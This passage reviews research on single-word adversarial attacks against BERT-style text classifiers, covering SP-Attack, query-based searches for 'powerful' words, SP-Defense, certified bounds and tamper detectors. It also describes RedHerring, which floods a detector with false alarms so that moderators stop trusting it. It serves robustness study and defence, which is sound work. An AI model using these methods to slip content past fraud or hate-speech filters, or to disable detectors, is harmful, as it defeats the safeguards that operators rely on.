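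Xu and colleagues calculated BERT's exact ρ as 90.9% on news stories and 83.8% on film reviews, so the average word can flip about 9% of the news stories and 16% of the reviews. They report that the top 0.1% of words can flip "as much as" 38.7% of the news stories and 49.4% of the reviews. They probably mean "at least", because "Linux" alone can flip 49% of the news stories.

Xu and colleagues found that 95% of all words can each flip at least 6.5% of the news stories and 12.4% of the reviews. Even at those minimums, these words would account for about two-thirds of all the flips on news stories and nearly three-quarters on reviews. If almost any word can cause a flip, many flips probably depend more on the word removed than on the word inserted. For example, when "dull" is the only sign that a review is negative, replacing it with "Tuesday" may well turn the prediction positive. ρ therefore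 partly measures how often a classifier relies on one word of the sentence, which can be reasonable in a short review.

### Estimating the measures without trying every swap

The exact calculation is slow because it tries every word in every position. Xu and colleagues used about 20,000 words from BERT's vocabulary, leaving out punctuation and word fragments, so a 43-word news story has about 860,000 single-word variants. They sampled about 1,000 training sentences for each task. On a graphics processor, the calculation took 197 hours for the news stories, or about twelve minutes each, and 115 hours for the reviews, or about seven minutes each.

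Their faster method checks the most promising swaps first and stops when they no longer work. For each sentence, it follows these steps:

1. Replace one word with BERT's mask, the marker that stands for a hidden word, and run the classifier. Do this for each position in turn.
2. For each masked version, compute the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to the mask's embedding.
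3. Estimate the log-probability after putting each vocabulary word w into the gap:

   log P(correct label with w in the gap) ≈ log P(correct label with the mask in the gap) + (e_w − e_mask) · g,

   where e_w and e_mask are the embeddings of the word and the mask, and g is the gradient.
4. Sort all the swaps by this estimate, lowest first, and run the classifier on them in that order. Stop after m failures in a row.
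5. Sort the words by how many other sentences with the same label they have already flipped. Try each word in the position where its estimate is lowest, and again stop after m failures in a row.

Step 3 estimates the effect of a new word as HotFlip does, but starts from a gap instead of the original word. This requires one backward pass per position, while HotFlip requires one per sentence. However, the classifier's output for the masked sentence already gives the exact effect of removing the old word, so only the effect of the new word has to be estimated. In the toy filter, hiding "urgent" in "urgent wire transfer" leaves a score of −0.5 and a fraud probability of 0.378. If the mask has a weight of zero, the estimate for "bank" in the gap is 0.402, and the true value is 0.401.

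Step 5 catches words that the gradient ranks too low. If "Linux" has flipped the classifier's label on hundreds of sports stories, it is worth trying on the next one even if the gradient estimate is unpromising. Xu and colleagues also tried two simpler versions of the method, one that started from the original sentence without masks and one that checked only the most promising position for each word. Both gave less accurate results for the same computing time.

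The method runs the classifier on each altered sentence it tries, so every flip it counts is real. It can miss flips because it counts untried pairs as safe, so it may underestimate κ and overestimate ρ, but never the reverse. The result is exact if m has no limit. With m set at 512, the estimates of ρ for BERT were 91.5% on news stories and 86.4% on film reviews, compared with exact values of 90.9% and 83.8%. These figures imply that the method found about 93% of the flips on news stories and 84% of those on reviews. It needed around 12,000 queries per review, roughly 2% of the number needed for an exhaustive search.

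The error always makes a classifier look more robust than it is. This matters most when a developer compares two classifiers, because one may get a higher estimate only because its gradients are less useful for finding the word changes that fool it. Exhaustively checking 36 sentences on each classifier would help to reveal this. At seven to twelve minutes per sentence, that would take about 8 to 14 hours of computing time.

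### SP-Attack

SP-Attack uses the words with the highest κ to produce adversarial examples. The program takes the top 50 words and tries them in every position of the target sentence, in random order, until it has either 50 altered sentences that fool the classifier or no more to try. A 20-word sentence gives 1,000 candidates. It then scores each successful candidate:

score = 3 × similarity − 20 × (perplexity of the altered sentence / perplexity of the original).

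Similarity is the cosine between the Universal Sentence Encoder embeddings of the original text and the candidate. Perplexity, a standard measure of fluency, is computed with BERT and rises as a text becomes less probable. The program outputs the candidate with the highest score, and Xu and colleagues count it as a success if its similarity is above 0.8.

The weights in this formula heavily favour fluency. Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.95 and raises the perplexity by 10%, and another has a similarity of 0.82 and raises it by 5%. They score −19.15 and −18.54, so the program picks the second, although it barely passes the similarity check.

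The table shows the results for BERT on four collections of short texts. MR and SST-2 are both film reviews.

| Texts | Estimated ρ | SP-Attack's success rate | CLARE's success rate | CLARE, one-word successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 91.5% | 82.7% | 84.4% | 32.6% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 86.4% | 93.5% | 90.0% | 59.6% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 74.7% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 57.6% |
| Hate speech | 72.6% | 92.1% | 83.6% | 49.0% |

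By changing one word, SP-Attack did about as well as CLARE, which changes as many as necessary. SP-Attack beat the best older attack in four of the eight tests on BERT and DistilBERT. Against RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with more training, it beat CLARE only on hate speech, and its success rate on SST-2 was 68.1%, compared with CLARE's 88.2%.

SP-Attack's lead in one-word successes is probably smaller than the table suggests. CLARE's one-word figure equals its overall success rate multiplied by the share of its successes that changed one word, both for news stories (84.4% × 38.6% = 32.6%) and for MR (90.0% × 66.2% = 59.6%), so Xu and colleagues seem to have counted the one-word changes in CLARE's ordinary output. An attack designed to find one-word changes might have found more, since CLARE may have made two changes to a sentence when a different single change would have fooled the classifier.

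The attacks also follow different rules. TextFooler replaces a word only with a close neighbour of the same part of speech, while SP-Attack can use any of its 50 candidates, provided the whole sentence's similarity to the original stays above 0.8. Yoo and colleagues had shown that such rules can matter more than the search method. Xu and colleagues partly address this by raising the similarity and perplexity thresholds for all the attacks, and SP-Attack still did at least as well as the others on news stories and MR. But Chiang and Lee found that a similarity threshold does little to stop bad one-word swaps.

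The table also shows that ρ poorly predicts whether an attack will succeed. BERT's ρ was 17 percentage points higher on news stories than on SST-2, yet SP-Attack succeeded almost equally often on both. On MR, DistilBERT and BERT had similar ρ (85.6% and 86.4%), but SP-Attack succeeded on 73.2% of reviews against DistilBERT and 93.5% against BERT. An attacker needs only one word that works on a sentence and passes the quality checks, so it doesn't matter how many others would work. ρ might matter more for ordinary writers, who don't search for the worst word, although they don't pick words at random from the vocabulary either.

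The estimates of ρ in the table come from training sentences. For BERT on MR, ρ is 86.4% on training sentences but 77.2% on test sentences, which were not used to train the classifier. The gap is under two points for the other three collections, and on SST-2 the test figure is slightly higher. Test sentences are the better choice for a developer because a deployed classifier mostly handles new text. Clean accuracy can't replace either figure, since BERT was most accurate on hate speech, at 94.5%, but had its lowest ρ there.

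On film reviews, SP-Attack needed 470 queries per text, compared with 1,460 for CLARE. But it first has to estimate κ, which takes about 12,000 queries for each sentence in the sample, or about 12 million for 1,000 sentences. Because SP-Attack saves 990 queries per text, an attacker would have to attack more than 12,000 texts to use fewer queries overall. Lowd and Meek's query attacks on spam filters involved the same trade-off.

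### What human raters thought

Xu and colleagues chose 100 news stories and 100 MR texts that TextFooler, CLARE and SP-Attack had all successfully altered. Two paid raters scored each altered text from 1 to 5 for similarity to the original and for fluency, and answered whether it still belonged to its original label ("agree", "not sure" or "disagree").

| Texts and attack | Similarity | Fluency | Kept the label |
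|---|---|---|---|
| News, TextFooler | 3.40 | 3.41 | 80% |
| News, CLARE | 3.37 | 3.33 | 82% |
| News, SP-Attack | 3.47 | 3.39 | 87% |
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 3.93 | 3.47 | 69% |
| Film reviews, CLARE | 3.96 | 3.41 | 83% |
| Film reviews, SP-Attack | 4.02 | 3.48 | 93% |

SP-Attack was rated about the same as the other attacks on similarity and fluency, which is a little disappointing for an attack that changes only one word. It did better at preserving the label. Its ten-point lead over CLARE on film reviews is fairly convincing, but with 100 texts the five-point lead on news stories could be chance.

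Multiplying SP-Attack's success rate by the share of labels preserved gives a rough estimate of how often it finds a real error by the classifier. The result is about 72% for news stories (82.7% × 87%) and 87% for film reviews (93.5% × 93%). Xu and colleagues do not report these estimates themselves. The same calculation for CLARE gives about 69% and 75%. If these estimates are roughly right, changing one word per sentence can make BERT misclassify most of the sentences in both collections.

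The estimates may be too high. The raters judged only texts on which all three attacks had succeeded, and these may differ from the rest. They also saw a proposed label and said whether they agreed with it, which probably produces more agreement than asking them to choose a label themselves. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people gave the original label to 55% of CLARE's altered texts, far below the 82% and 83% here. In their study, TextFooler preserved the label much more often than CLARE did, while Xu and colleagues found the reverse on film reviews. The two studies used different texts and thresholds, but their results for the older attacks differ so much that the 87% and 93% for the new one need to be replicated. It would help to include unaltered texts, which Xu and colleagues don't report doing.

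The estimates could be too low because SP-Attack submits only one of up to 50 successful candidates to the raters, chosen mainly for fluency. Where that candidate's label had changed, another might have kept the original label.

### Flips that ought to happen

The human ratings apply to SP-Attack's output, not to κ and ρ, which count every changed prediction, even when the new word changes the text's meaning. If "bad" replaces "good" in a review and the classifier correctly changes its label, that still counts as a flip and lowers ρ.

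This affects some tasks much more than others. On news stories, seven of the ten words with the highest κ relate to technology. "Linux" flips nearly half of the stories, and Xu and colleagues reasonably argue that a sports or business report doesn't become a technology story because one of its words is now "Linux". On film reviews, most of the top ten are negative words such as "never". Putting "never" into a favourable review may reverse its meaning, so some of these flips are correct.

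Xu and colleagues deleted these words from sentences to try to show that the classifier gives them too much weight. Accuracy on the news stories hardly changed, so the classifier could identify the topic without the deleted words. Accuracy on film reviews fell further, but stayed above 70% for eight of the ten words. They concluded that the rest of the sentence usually gives enough evidence to classify it. The argument works well for news but is weaker for reviews, because they scored the shortened reviews against the original labels, and deleting "never" can change the correct label.

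Hate speech is the hardest case because adding or replacing a single slur can change whether a post is hateful. BERT's low ρ of 72.6% on hate speech may partly reflect correct responses to such changes. SP-Attack succeeded on 92.1% of the posts, but Xu and colleagues collected no human ratings for hate speech, so there is no way to tell how many of those successes were real errors.

A higher ρ is not always better. A classifier that gave every text the same label would have a ρ of 100%, because no word could flip a sentence it had labelled correctly. A classifier that ignored "not" would also have a higher ρ than one that handled it correctly. The ideal value is below 100%, depends on the task, and is unknown for all four collections. A change in ρ is therefore easier to interpret if clean accuracy stays the same and the classifier still responds to edits that change the correct label, such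 as those that Gardner and colleagues collected.

One solution is to measure the two kinds of edit separately, as *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) does when testing language models on programming tasks. Some edits replace an ordinary term with an obscure technical synonym, and the model should give the same answer. Others change the task with a single word, such as "max" to "min", and the answer should change too. The same division would work for κ, with one figure for synonyms and another for opposites. It would require a reliable list of synonyms for each word in context, but Chiang and Lee found that the usual sources don't provide one.

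The same difficulty appears in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which tests models that score texts, including those that search engines use to rank passages. It counts a failure whenever a single change raises a passage's score. Failure rates stayed high for word swaps proposed by a masked language model, even after training meant to prevent such failures. The paper notes that many of these may not be real failures, because the new word could be valid in its context.

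### Who could use a list of powerful words

The fast estimate of κ needs gradients, which require access to the classifier's weights, but SP-Attack itself needs only the list of words and the classifier's output. Xu and colleagues describe an insider attack in which an employee calculates κ and leaks the most powerful words to outsiders. Such a leak would be hard to notice because fifty words fit in a short message and don't look like stolen software.

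An insider may not be necessary, however, because κ depends only on the classifier's labels, and the gradients only speed up the search. An outsider could measure one word's κ on 100 film reviews of 32 words each with 3,200 queries. Measuring all 20,000 words this way would take 64 million queries, but an outsider could test only likely words. Anyone trying to make stories look like technology news would think of "Linux" and "online" early on, and testing 20 such guesses on 100 news stories of 43 words each would take 86,000 queries, which is fewer than the number Lowd and Meek considered reasonable for a spammer.

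An attacker could also compute κ on their own classifier and hope that the same words work on the target, as some of Wallace and colleagues' universal triggers did. Xu and colleagues don't report testing this. Such a test would show whether keeping the weights secret protects the list.

The results so far cover news topics, film reviews and hate speech, in English texts that average between 20 and 43 words. None of the tests involved fraud messages or clinical notes. κ depends heavily on the task, as the different top words for news and reviews show, so a bank or hospital would have to recalculate it for its own classifier. Longer documents may contain more evidence for the correct label, which would make a single word less powerful, but they also have more positions to try.

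### MIT's news article and the paper

Most people who have heard of this work probably know it from Chandler's August 2025 MIT News article, which differs from the paper on two important points.

According to the article, a large language model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and if they do but the classifier labels them differently, the sentence is adversarial. The paper instead uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a much simpler model, with the threshold of 0.8, and has human raters check a sample. Chandler also describes using language models to find words related to the most powerful ones, while the paper ranks the whole vocabulary by κ. The journal version's title mentions "LLMs", but the language models in the experiments are BERT and its relatives. The article quotes Kalyan Veeramachaneni, the paper's senior author, and may describe how his group works now. But it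 would lead readers to think that the published success rates had passed a stricter test of meaning than they did.

The article also reports that 0.1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all reversals "in some specific applications". This is inconsistent with the paper's figures if a reversal means any word flipping any sentence. The average word flips 16.2% of the film reviews, so even if 0.1% of words flipped every review, they would produce only about 0.6% of all flips. On news stories, where the average word flips 9.1%, the maximum is about 1.1%. "Almost half" probably comes from the 49.4% of film reviews that a word in the top 0.1% can flip.

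By the paper's figures, blocking twenty or thirty words would leave about 99% of the flips in place, because nearly every word in the vocabulary can flip some sentences. If those words caused half of all flips, as in the other version, blocking them would remove much of the problem. A short list is still useful for testing. Using only 50 words against BERT, SP-Attack found a successful change for more than 80% of the sentences in each of the four collections. A developer can therefore learn from a few hundred queries per sentence whether the sentence has a weak spot, but not how many it has.

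## Defences and what they achieve, 2019 to 2026

A developer who finds sentences that fool a classifier can add them to its training data with their correct labels. Lowd and Meek did this with padded spam in 2005, and researchers now call it adversarial training. In certified robustness, the developer instead tries to prove that no swap from a stated set can change the label. A detector leaves the classifier as it is and checks each incoming text for signs of tampering.

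### Adversarial training with synonyms

Adversarial training needs many altered texts, and TextFooler makes hundreds of queries to produce one. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) therefore introduces a faster attack called A2T. It ranks the words of a text by their gradients, which takes one backward pass instead of one query per word. It then tries synonyms until the classifier's predicted label changes. The classifier trains on both the altered texts and the originals.

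After this training, A2T fooled BERT on 11.5% to 15.6% of texts, depending on the dataset. Before it, the rate was about 21% to 53%, judging by the drops that Yoo and Qi report. But this is an easy test, because BERT had trained on the same attack.

They also tested the trained classifier on texts that had already fooled an ordinary BERT. It correctly labelled 94% of TextFooler's altered full-length film reviews, but only 58% of TextFooler's altered film-review sentences and 32% of BAE's. The 94% probably overstates the benefit of the training. Jin and colleagues had found that two older networks with no defence labelled about 85% of such reviews correctly, since the alterations were tailored to BERT. The 32% may understate the benefit, because people in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave BAE's altered texts their original label only 55% of the time.

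### How SP-Defense chooses its words

SP-Defense, which Xu and colleagues designed against single-word changes, doesn't require synonyms. It replaces one word of a training sentence, keeps the sentence's label, and chooses the new word in one of three ways:

- **By gradient.** It makes the swap that HotFlip's estimate ranks as the most damaging.
- **At random.** It puts a random vocabulary word in a random position.
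- **By class.** It inserts a word that is much more common in another class. A word qualifies if the logarithm of its frequency there exceeds the logarithm of its frequency in the sentence's own class by more than 1, which makes it at least 2.7 times as frequent. This method can supply words outside the classifier's vocabulary, which an attacker might also use.

Half of each training batch gets gradient-chosen swaps, and the rest is a random mixture of original sentences, random swaps and class-specific swaps. If the three are equally likely, only five or six sentences in a batch of 32 are unaltered. Training continues for 20,000 batches, doubling the classifier's total.

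The table shows how often SP-Attack, the single-word attack by the same group, succeeded after each kind of training.

| Classifier and texts | No defence | Random swaps only | A2T | SP-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news stories | 82.7% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 33.7% |
| BERT, film reviews (MR) | 93.5% | 84.2% | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| BERT, film reviews (SST-2) | 82.1% | 77.9% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| BERT, hate speech | 92.1% | 89.2% | 87.3% | 64.4% |
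| DistilBERT, news stories | 89.9% | 69.5% | 64.8% | 43.1% |
| DistilBERT, film reviews (MR) | 73.2% | 92.2% | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| DistilBERT, film reviews (SST-2) | 85.1% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 73.0% |
| DistilBERT, hate speech | 94.2% | 91.3% | 89.5% | 68.4% |

SP-Defense had the lowest attack success rate in seven of the eight rows, but it stopped most attacks only on news stories. On the other collections, changing one word still fooled the classifier on 62% to 73% of the sentences it had labelled correctly. SP-Defense also lowered the success rates of TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, which can change several words, in 20 of 24 tests.

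SP-Defense made no difference to DistilBERT on the MR film reviews, and the other two kinds of training made it easier to attack. The undefended classifier's 73.2% is unusually low compared with the other seven, which range from 82% to 94%. The low figure may come from a lucky training run, in which case SP-Defense did help. Repeating the training a few times with different random starting points would show whether luck explains it.

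A2T also had less training than SP-Defense. It made three passes through the data, or 30,000 original sentences for a dataset of 10,000, while SP-Defense used 640,000 sentences. This could explain some of SP-Defense's lead. However, the classifier trained only on random swaps did much worse than SP-Defense even though both were trained for 20,000 batches, so the choice of words matters.

### Robust on the training sentences

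Single-word robustness, ρ, is the share of sentence-word pairs in which the word can't flip the classifier's label for the sentence. Measuring ρ on training sentences makes a defence look much more effective than measuring it on test sentences. For BERT on MR, SP-Defense raised ρ from 86.4% to 99.8% on training sentences, but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test sentences. It therefore removed nearly 99% of the possible flips on training sentences and about a quarter of those on test sentences. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, about 3,400 of them could still flip an average test sentence.

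The classifier seems to have learned the labels of particular sentences rather than a general rule about which words to ignore. With 10,000 training sentences, 640,000 examples would include each sentence about 64 times, mostly with a different word changed. The 99.8% may also be too high because the fast estimate of ρ uses gradients to find flips, and SP-Defense trains the classifier to resist swaps chosen using gradients. The gap was smaller on news stories, where ρ reached 97.4% on training sentences and 94.1% on test sentences.

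### Teaching a classifier to ignore "not"

When SP-Defense replaces a word in a sentence, it keeps the original label whatever the new word is. If it changes "a good film" to "a bad film", it trains the classifier to label the second sentence as positive too.

Random swaps seldom reverse a text's meaning, because a random word out of 20,000 is unlikely to be an opposite. They can still remove a word that matters. For example, changing "not" to "Tuesday" turns "not good" into "Tuesday good" but leaves the label negative. In a 20-word review whose label depends on one word, a random swap replaces that word 5% of the time, so most labels remain reasonable.

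The gradient-chosen and class-specific swaps are more concerning because, by design, they favour words that point to another label. For a positive review, the class-specific list would include words such as "worst". For a harmless post in the hate-speech collection, it would include slurs, and adding one may make the post hateful.

SP-Defense lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points and raised it slightly on news stories, so the classifiers can't have stopped using such words altogether. But ordinary test sets contain few pairs of sentences that differ by one decisive word, so a classifier could get worse at telling such pairs apart without losing clean accuracy. For BERT on hate speech, ρ on test sentences rose from 71.4% to 92.5%, and some of the flips that disappeared may have been correct. Xu and colleagues report no test on edits that should change the label, like those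 that Gardner and colleagues collected. A2T is less likely to make a classifier miss such edits because it uses synonyms, but it also never trains the classifier to ignore "Linux" in a sports story.

### Proving that no synonym works

A failed attack doesn't prove that a text is safe from attack, because a better search might have succeeded. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia and colleagues looked for a proof that covers every permitted combination of synonyms at once. They used interval bound propagation, which calculates lower and upper bounds on the value each number in the network could take.

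The method starts with a list of permitted replacements for each word. For each number in a word's embedding, it finds the lowest and highest values among the word and its replacements. It then carries these ranges through the network one layer at a time. For a weighted sum, the lower bound uses the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. The upper bound does the reverse. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest for every other label, no permitted replacement can change the answer.

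The toy fraud filter needs only one layer. Suppose that "urgent" (1.2) may become "immediate" (1.0) or "pressing" (0.8), and that "wire" (0.9) may become "cable" (0.1). "Transfer" (0.6) has no permitted replacement. The message "Urgent wire transfer" then has a score between

−2.0 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.6 = −0.5 and −2.0 + 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.7.

The range includes zero, so it does not prove that the filter will stop every version of the message, and "pressing cable transfer" does get through. Adding "password", with a weight of 1.5 and no permitted replacement, changes the range to 1.0 to 2.2, which proves that the filter will stop all six versions. A 20-word text with eight replacements for each word has about 10^19 versions, but the calculation takes only one pass through the network.

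In a deeper network, the ranges become too wide because the method doesn't account for two numbers depending on the same word. Suppose that two units both output the weight of "wire" or its replacement, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the calculated range is −0.8 to 0.8. Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by training the network to minimise the upper bound on its loss, which makes the ranges much tighter. However, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges grow exponentially with depth and that the method gave no usable result for BERT.

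Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text, instead of using ranges, and derives a statistical guarantee from the results. Hauser and colleagues' defence similarly adds up the scores of eight reworded copies, but it gives no guarantee. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* describes CISS, a smoothing method with a certified accuracy of 76.45% on full film reviews and 90.58% on Yelp reviews. Certified accuracy is the share of all test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. SAFER, an older smoothing method, gained some robustness but lowered clean accuracy from 96% to 82%.

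If an attacker may change only one word, a developer can run the classifier on every permitted variant of a text to check whether any of them changes the result. A 20-word sentence with eight permitted replacements per word has 160 variants, and a 215-word review has 1,720. This check gives an exact answer for any classifier, including BERT, with no special training. The more difficult mathematical proofs are needed only when several words can change at once.

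### Growth bounds

Interval bounds are also slow to train and can reduce accuracy badly. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, propose limiting how quickly a network's outputs can change. Their growth bound matrix, M, contains a number for each pair of input and output, and that number is at least as large as the steepest slope between them anywhere in the permitted range. If a swap changes the inputs by amounts δ_j, then

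change in output i ≤ the sum, over all inputs j, of M_ij × |δ_j|.

In the toy filter, every slope is 1 and replacing "wire" (0.9) with "cable" (0.1) changes the input by 0.8. The score can therefore change by up to 0.8, so a message 0.7 above the threshold isn't safe. If training halved every slope to 0.5, the score could change by only 0.4, and a message still 0.7 above the threshold would be safe. Bouri and Saoud add the sum of all the entries in M to the training loss, which pushes the network towards smaller slopes.

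This defence raised the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM on full film reviews attacked by PWWS from 0.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 89.6%, slightly higher than without the defence. Each pass through the training data took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for training with interval bounds. The defence helped S4, a newer kind of network, less, and its accuracy under three attacks was 43% to 53%.

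Bouri and Saoud also claim a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on the film reviews, but this is the accuracy that remained after a particle swarm attack. They don't report the share of texts that the bound proves robust. The LSTM bound covers a single step of the network, so a proof for a whole review would have to track the possible changes through every later word and the final layer.

The reported gain for BERT is even larger. Under TextFooler, BERT kept 90.6% accuracy with the defence and 10.3% without it. However, the bound does not cover BERT's own layers, so a swap could change BERT's output by an unknown amount before it reached the part of the network that the bound covers. The test used 500 reviews, and a result this good needs independent replication.

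In June 2026, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, added a limit on curvature, which measures how quickly the slopes themselves change. Their new bound is the old one plus a second term:

change in output i ≤ the sum of M_ij × |δ_j| + ½ × the sum of T_ijk × |δ_j| × |δ_k|,

where T_ijk limits the curvature for each pair of inputs. They say that this gives tighter guarantees, but the formula can't do so for a given network. M already covers the steepest slope anywhere, so the first term is a valid limit by itself and the second only makes it looser. Penalising curvature might still help in training, by producing a smoother network.

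The reported gains of up to 23.4 points come mostly from a change in which texts the researchers counted. The 2026 paper measures accuracy under attack only on texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The earlier figures beside it seem to cover all texts, since the 2025 paper drew its test sample at random. For the bidirectional LSTM under PWWS, the table multiplies the new figures by clean accuracy to make them roughly comparable with the earlier ones. Yahoo! Answers is a collection of questions and answers on ten topics.

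| Defence | Film reviews, clean | Film reviews, attacked | Yahoo! Answers, clean | Yahoo! Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 0.2% | 74.7% | 12.2% |
| Interval bounds | 77.6% | 67.5% | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| Growth bounds (2025) | 89.6% | 76.8% | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Growth bounds with curvature (2026), converted | 88.4% | 76.1% | 66.4% | 58.4% |

On this basis, the new method is no better than the old one on film reviews and clearly worse on Yahoo! Answers. Its headline result, 90.7% for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, falls to about 57%, compared with 67% for the 2025 method.

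### Words outside the synonym set

A proof covers only the replacements on its list. In both growth-bound papers, each word's list contains up to eight nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in GloVe, a widely used table of word embeddings. "Linux" is unlikely to be on that list for any word in a football report, so the proof would not cover most of the single-word changes that SP-Attack finds. It would not cover misspellings or CLARE's inserted words either. Bouri and Saoud criticise other certified defences for assuming that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, but their own bound has much the same problem, because the defender must know how far a swap can move the embedding.

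In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, BERT with SAFER kept only 9.5% accuracy under TextFooler, slightly less than BERT with no defence. A possible reason is that TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbours for each word, and many of them could be missing from SAFER's list of synonyms.

A longer list of allowed word substitutions covers more attacks but also includes swaps that should change the label, such as "bad" for "good". A classifier proven robust to every swap on that list would have to give a text the same label with either word.

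### Detecting replaced words

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use a language model that already knows how to spot replaced words. ELECTRA's training involves two networks. One fills gaps in a sentence with plausible words, and the other, the discriminator, learns to tell which words are not original. RTD-Guard uses the discriminator without further training:

1. Score each word or word piece by how likely it is to be a replacement.
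2. Hide the five with the highest scores.
3. Run the classifier on the text before and after hiding them.
4. Flag the text if the probability of the original prediction changes by more than a threshold, normally 0.3.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news story about phishing, and the classifier's label changed from science and technology to world news. Hiding the suspicious words restored the correct label with 96% confidence.

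Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on news stories, full film reviews and Yelp reviews altered by TextFooler, the stricter version of TextFooler, PWWS and BAE. With the threshold set to flag 10% of unaltered texts, it caught 96.3% to 100% of the altered ones. A detector that measured how improbable the text was under the language model GPT-2 caught 14% to 70%.

A 10% false-alarm rate is a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are adversarial. The detector would catch about 98 of them but also flag 990 ordinary messages, so only 9% of its alarms would be real. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but Zhu and colleagues don't give detection rates for one.

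They also don't report results by the number of words changed. "Linux" in a football report would probably stand out, while "films" in place of "film" might not. The median length of the texts ranged from 44 to 161 words. Hiding five words in a 20-word sentence removes a quarter of the text, which could change the prediction even if nobody had tampered with the sentence.

### Detecting unstable embeddings

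Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, look at the classifier's internal embeddings instead of its output. Their program ranks the words by gradient, hides each of the top 20 in turn, and measures how far the embedding of the whole text moves:

sensitivity = 1 − cosine(embedding of the text, embedding with the word hidden).

The average sensitivity was 0.028 for altered texts and 0.014 for unaltered ones. A small neural network then uses the sensitivities and the importance of the words to decide whether someone has altered the text. Hiding random words gave almost the same two-to-one ratio, which suggests that the embedding of an altered text is unstable as a whole and not only at the changed words. But gradient ranking detected altered texts better, with an accuracy of 75.5% to 96.8% depending on the texts, the classifier and the attack.

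Half of the test texts were adversarial, so these figures are hard to compare with RTD-Guard's. If missed attacks and false alarms were equally common, 85% accuracy would mean a 15% false-alarm rate, but Tuck and Verma don't report the two separately. Their method also needs access to the classifier's internals and labelled examples of attacks. It usually worked on attacks it hadn't trained on. The one clear exception was a detector trained on misspellings, whose F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.94 on other misspellings but 0.65 on BERT-Attack's word swaps.

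Zhu and colleagues argue that gradients are a poor way to choose which words to hide. Gradients pick out the changed words in an altered text, but in an unaltered text they pick out the words that carry the meaning, such as "excellent" in a review. Hiding those words also changes the prediction, which causes a false alarm. The discriminator instead selects words that don't fit, which in unaltered text are more often names and rare terms. Tuck and Verma partly avoid the problem by hiding one word at a time and training a network to recognise the resulting pattern.

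### Attacking the detector

An attacker can also make a detector useless by causing too many false alarms. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, describes a website where human moderators check every text that a detector flags. The attacker adds words that set off the detector but don't change the classifier's correct label. Moderators keep finding nothing wrong, and eventually they stop trusting the detector or the company turns it off.

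RedHerring finds the words that most affect the classifier's output, as TextFooler does, and uses BERT to suggest new words to insert beside them. It keeps a suggestion if the detector flags the text as adversarial and the classifier still labels it correctly. It needs query access to both programs, including their scores.

Rusert tested the RedHerring attack against three detectors, with several classifiers, on news stories and film reviews. The attack raised the share of texts that the detectors flagged by 12 to 80 percentage points. Rusert lists these increases as false-positive rates, but the accuracy figures imply that the detectors flagged 25% to 97% of the altered texts. Before the attack, they had flagged 8% to 51% of the same texts, with the most false alarms on short reviews. The classifiers became slightly more accurate under the attack, because RedHerring rejects any word that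 would make them fail.

It is debatable whether these are false alarms, since someone had tampered with the texts. They are still a nuisance to a moderator, who sees a correct label and has nothing to fix. When three people judged 40 of the texts, their majority verdict agreed with the detector 41% of the time, compared with 87% for unaltered texts.

Training one of the detectors on RedHerring's texts raised its accuracy on new ones by only five to nine points, leaving it below 17%. Rusert got better results with a simpler fix. Attacks often leave a classifier with low confidence in its wrong answer, so the fix is to ignore alarms when the classifier's confidence is very high. Ignoring alarms above a confidence of about 0.9 raised one detector's accuracy on RedHerring's news stories from 35% to 83%, but lowered its detection of PWWS from 97% to 89%. An attacker could exploit this rule by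 looking for changes that make the classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence, as HotFlip's character changes did in 2017.

Rusert tested three detectors, but not RTD-Guard or Tuck and Verma's detector. Zhu and colleagues used only attacks that target the classifier, not the detector, so their detection rates would probably be lower against an attacker who could query both.

### Protection, accuracy and running cost

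The table compares one example of each kind of defence. The figures come from different tests, so they show the kind of trade-off involved but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Defence | Protection | Accuracy on ordinary text | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP-Defense on BERT | SP-Attack still succeeds on 34% to 69% of texts | Between 1.3 points lower and 0.6 points higher | Twice as many training batches; no extra work per text |
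| Interval bounds on a two-directional LSTM | Proof for listed synonyms only; 67.5% accuracy on film reviews under PWWS | 11.5 points lower on film reviews | Slow training; no extra work per text unless the operator wants a proof |
| RTD-Guard beside BERT | Catches 96% to 100% of altered texts | Labels unchanged, but 10% of honest texts flagged | No training; about four times the computing time per text |

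RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds to check 2,444 news stories, while the classifier alone took 8.9 seconds. Zhu and colleagues call the difference marginal, and 14 milliseconds per story is fast enough for most uses. Human review is likely to be a much larger burden, since an operator with 100,000 honest messages a day would have to review about 10,000 of them.

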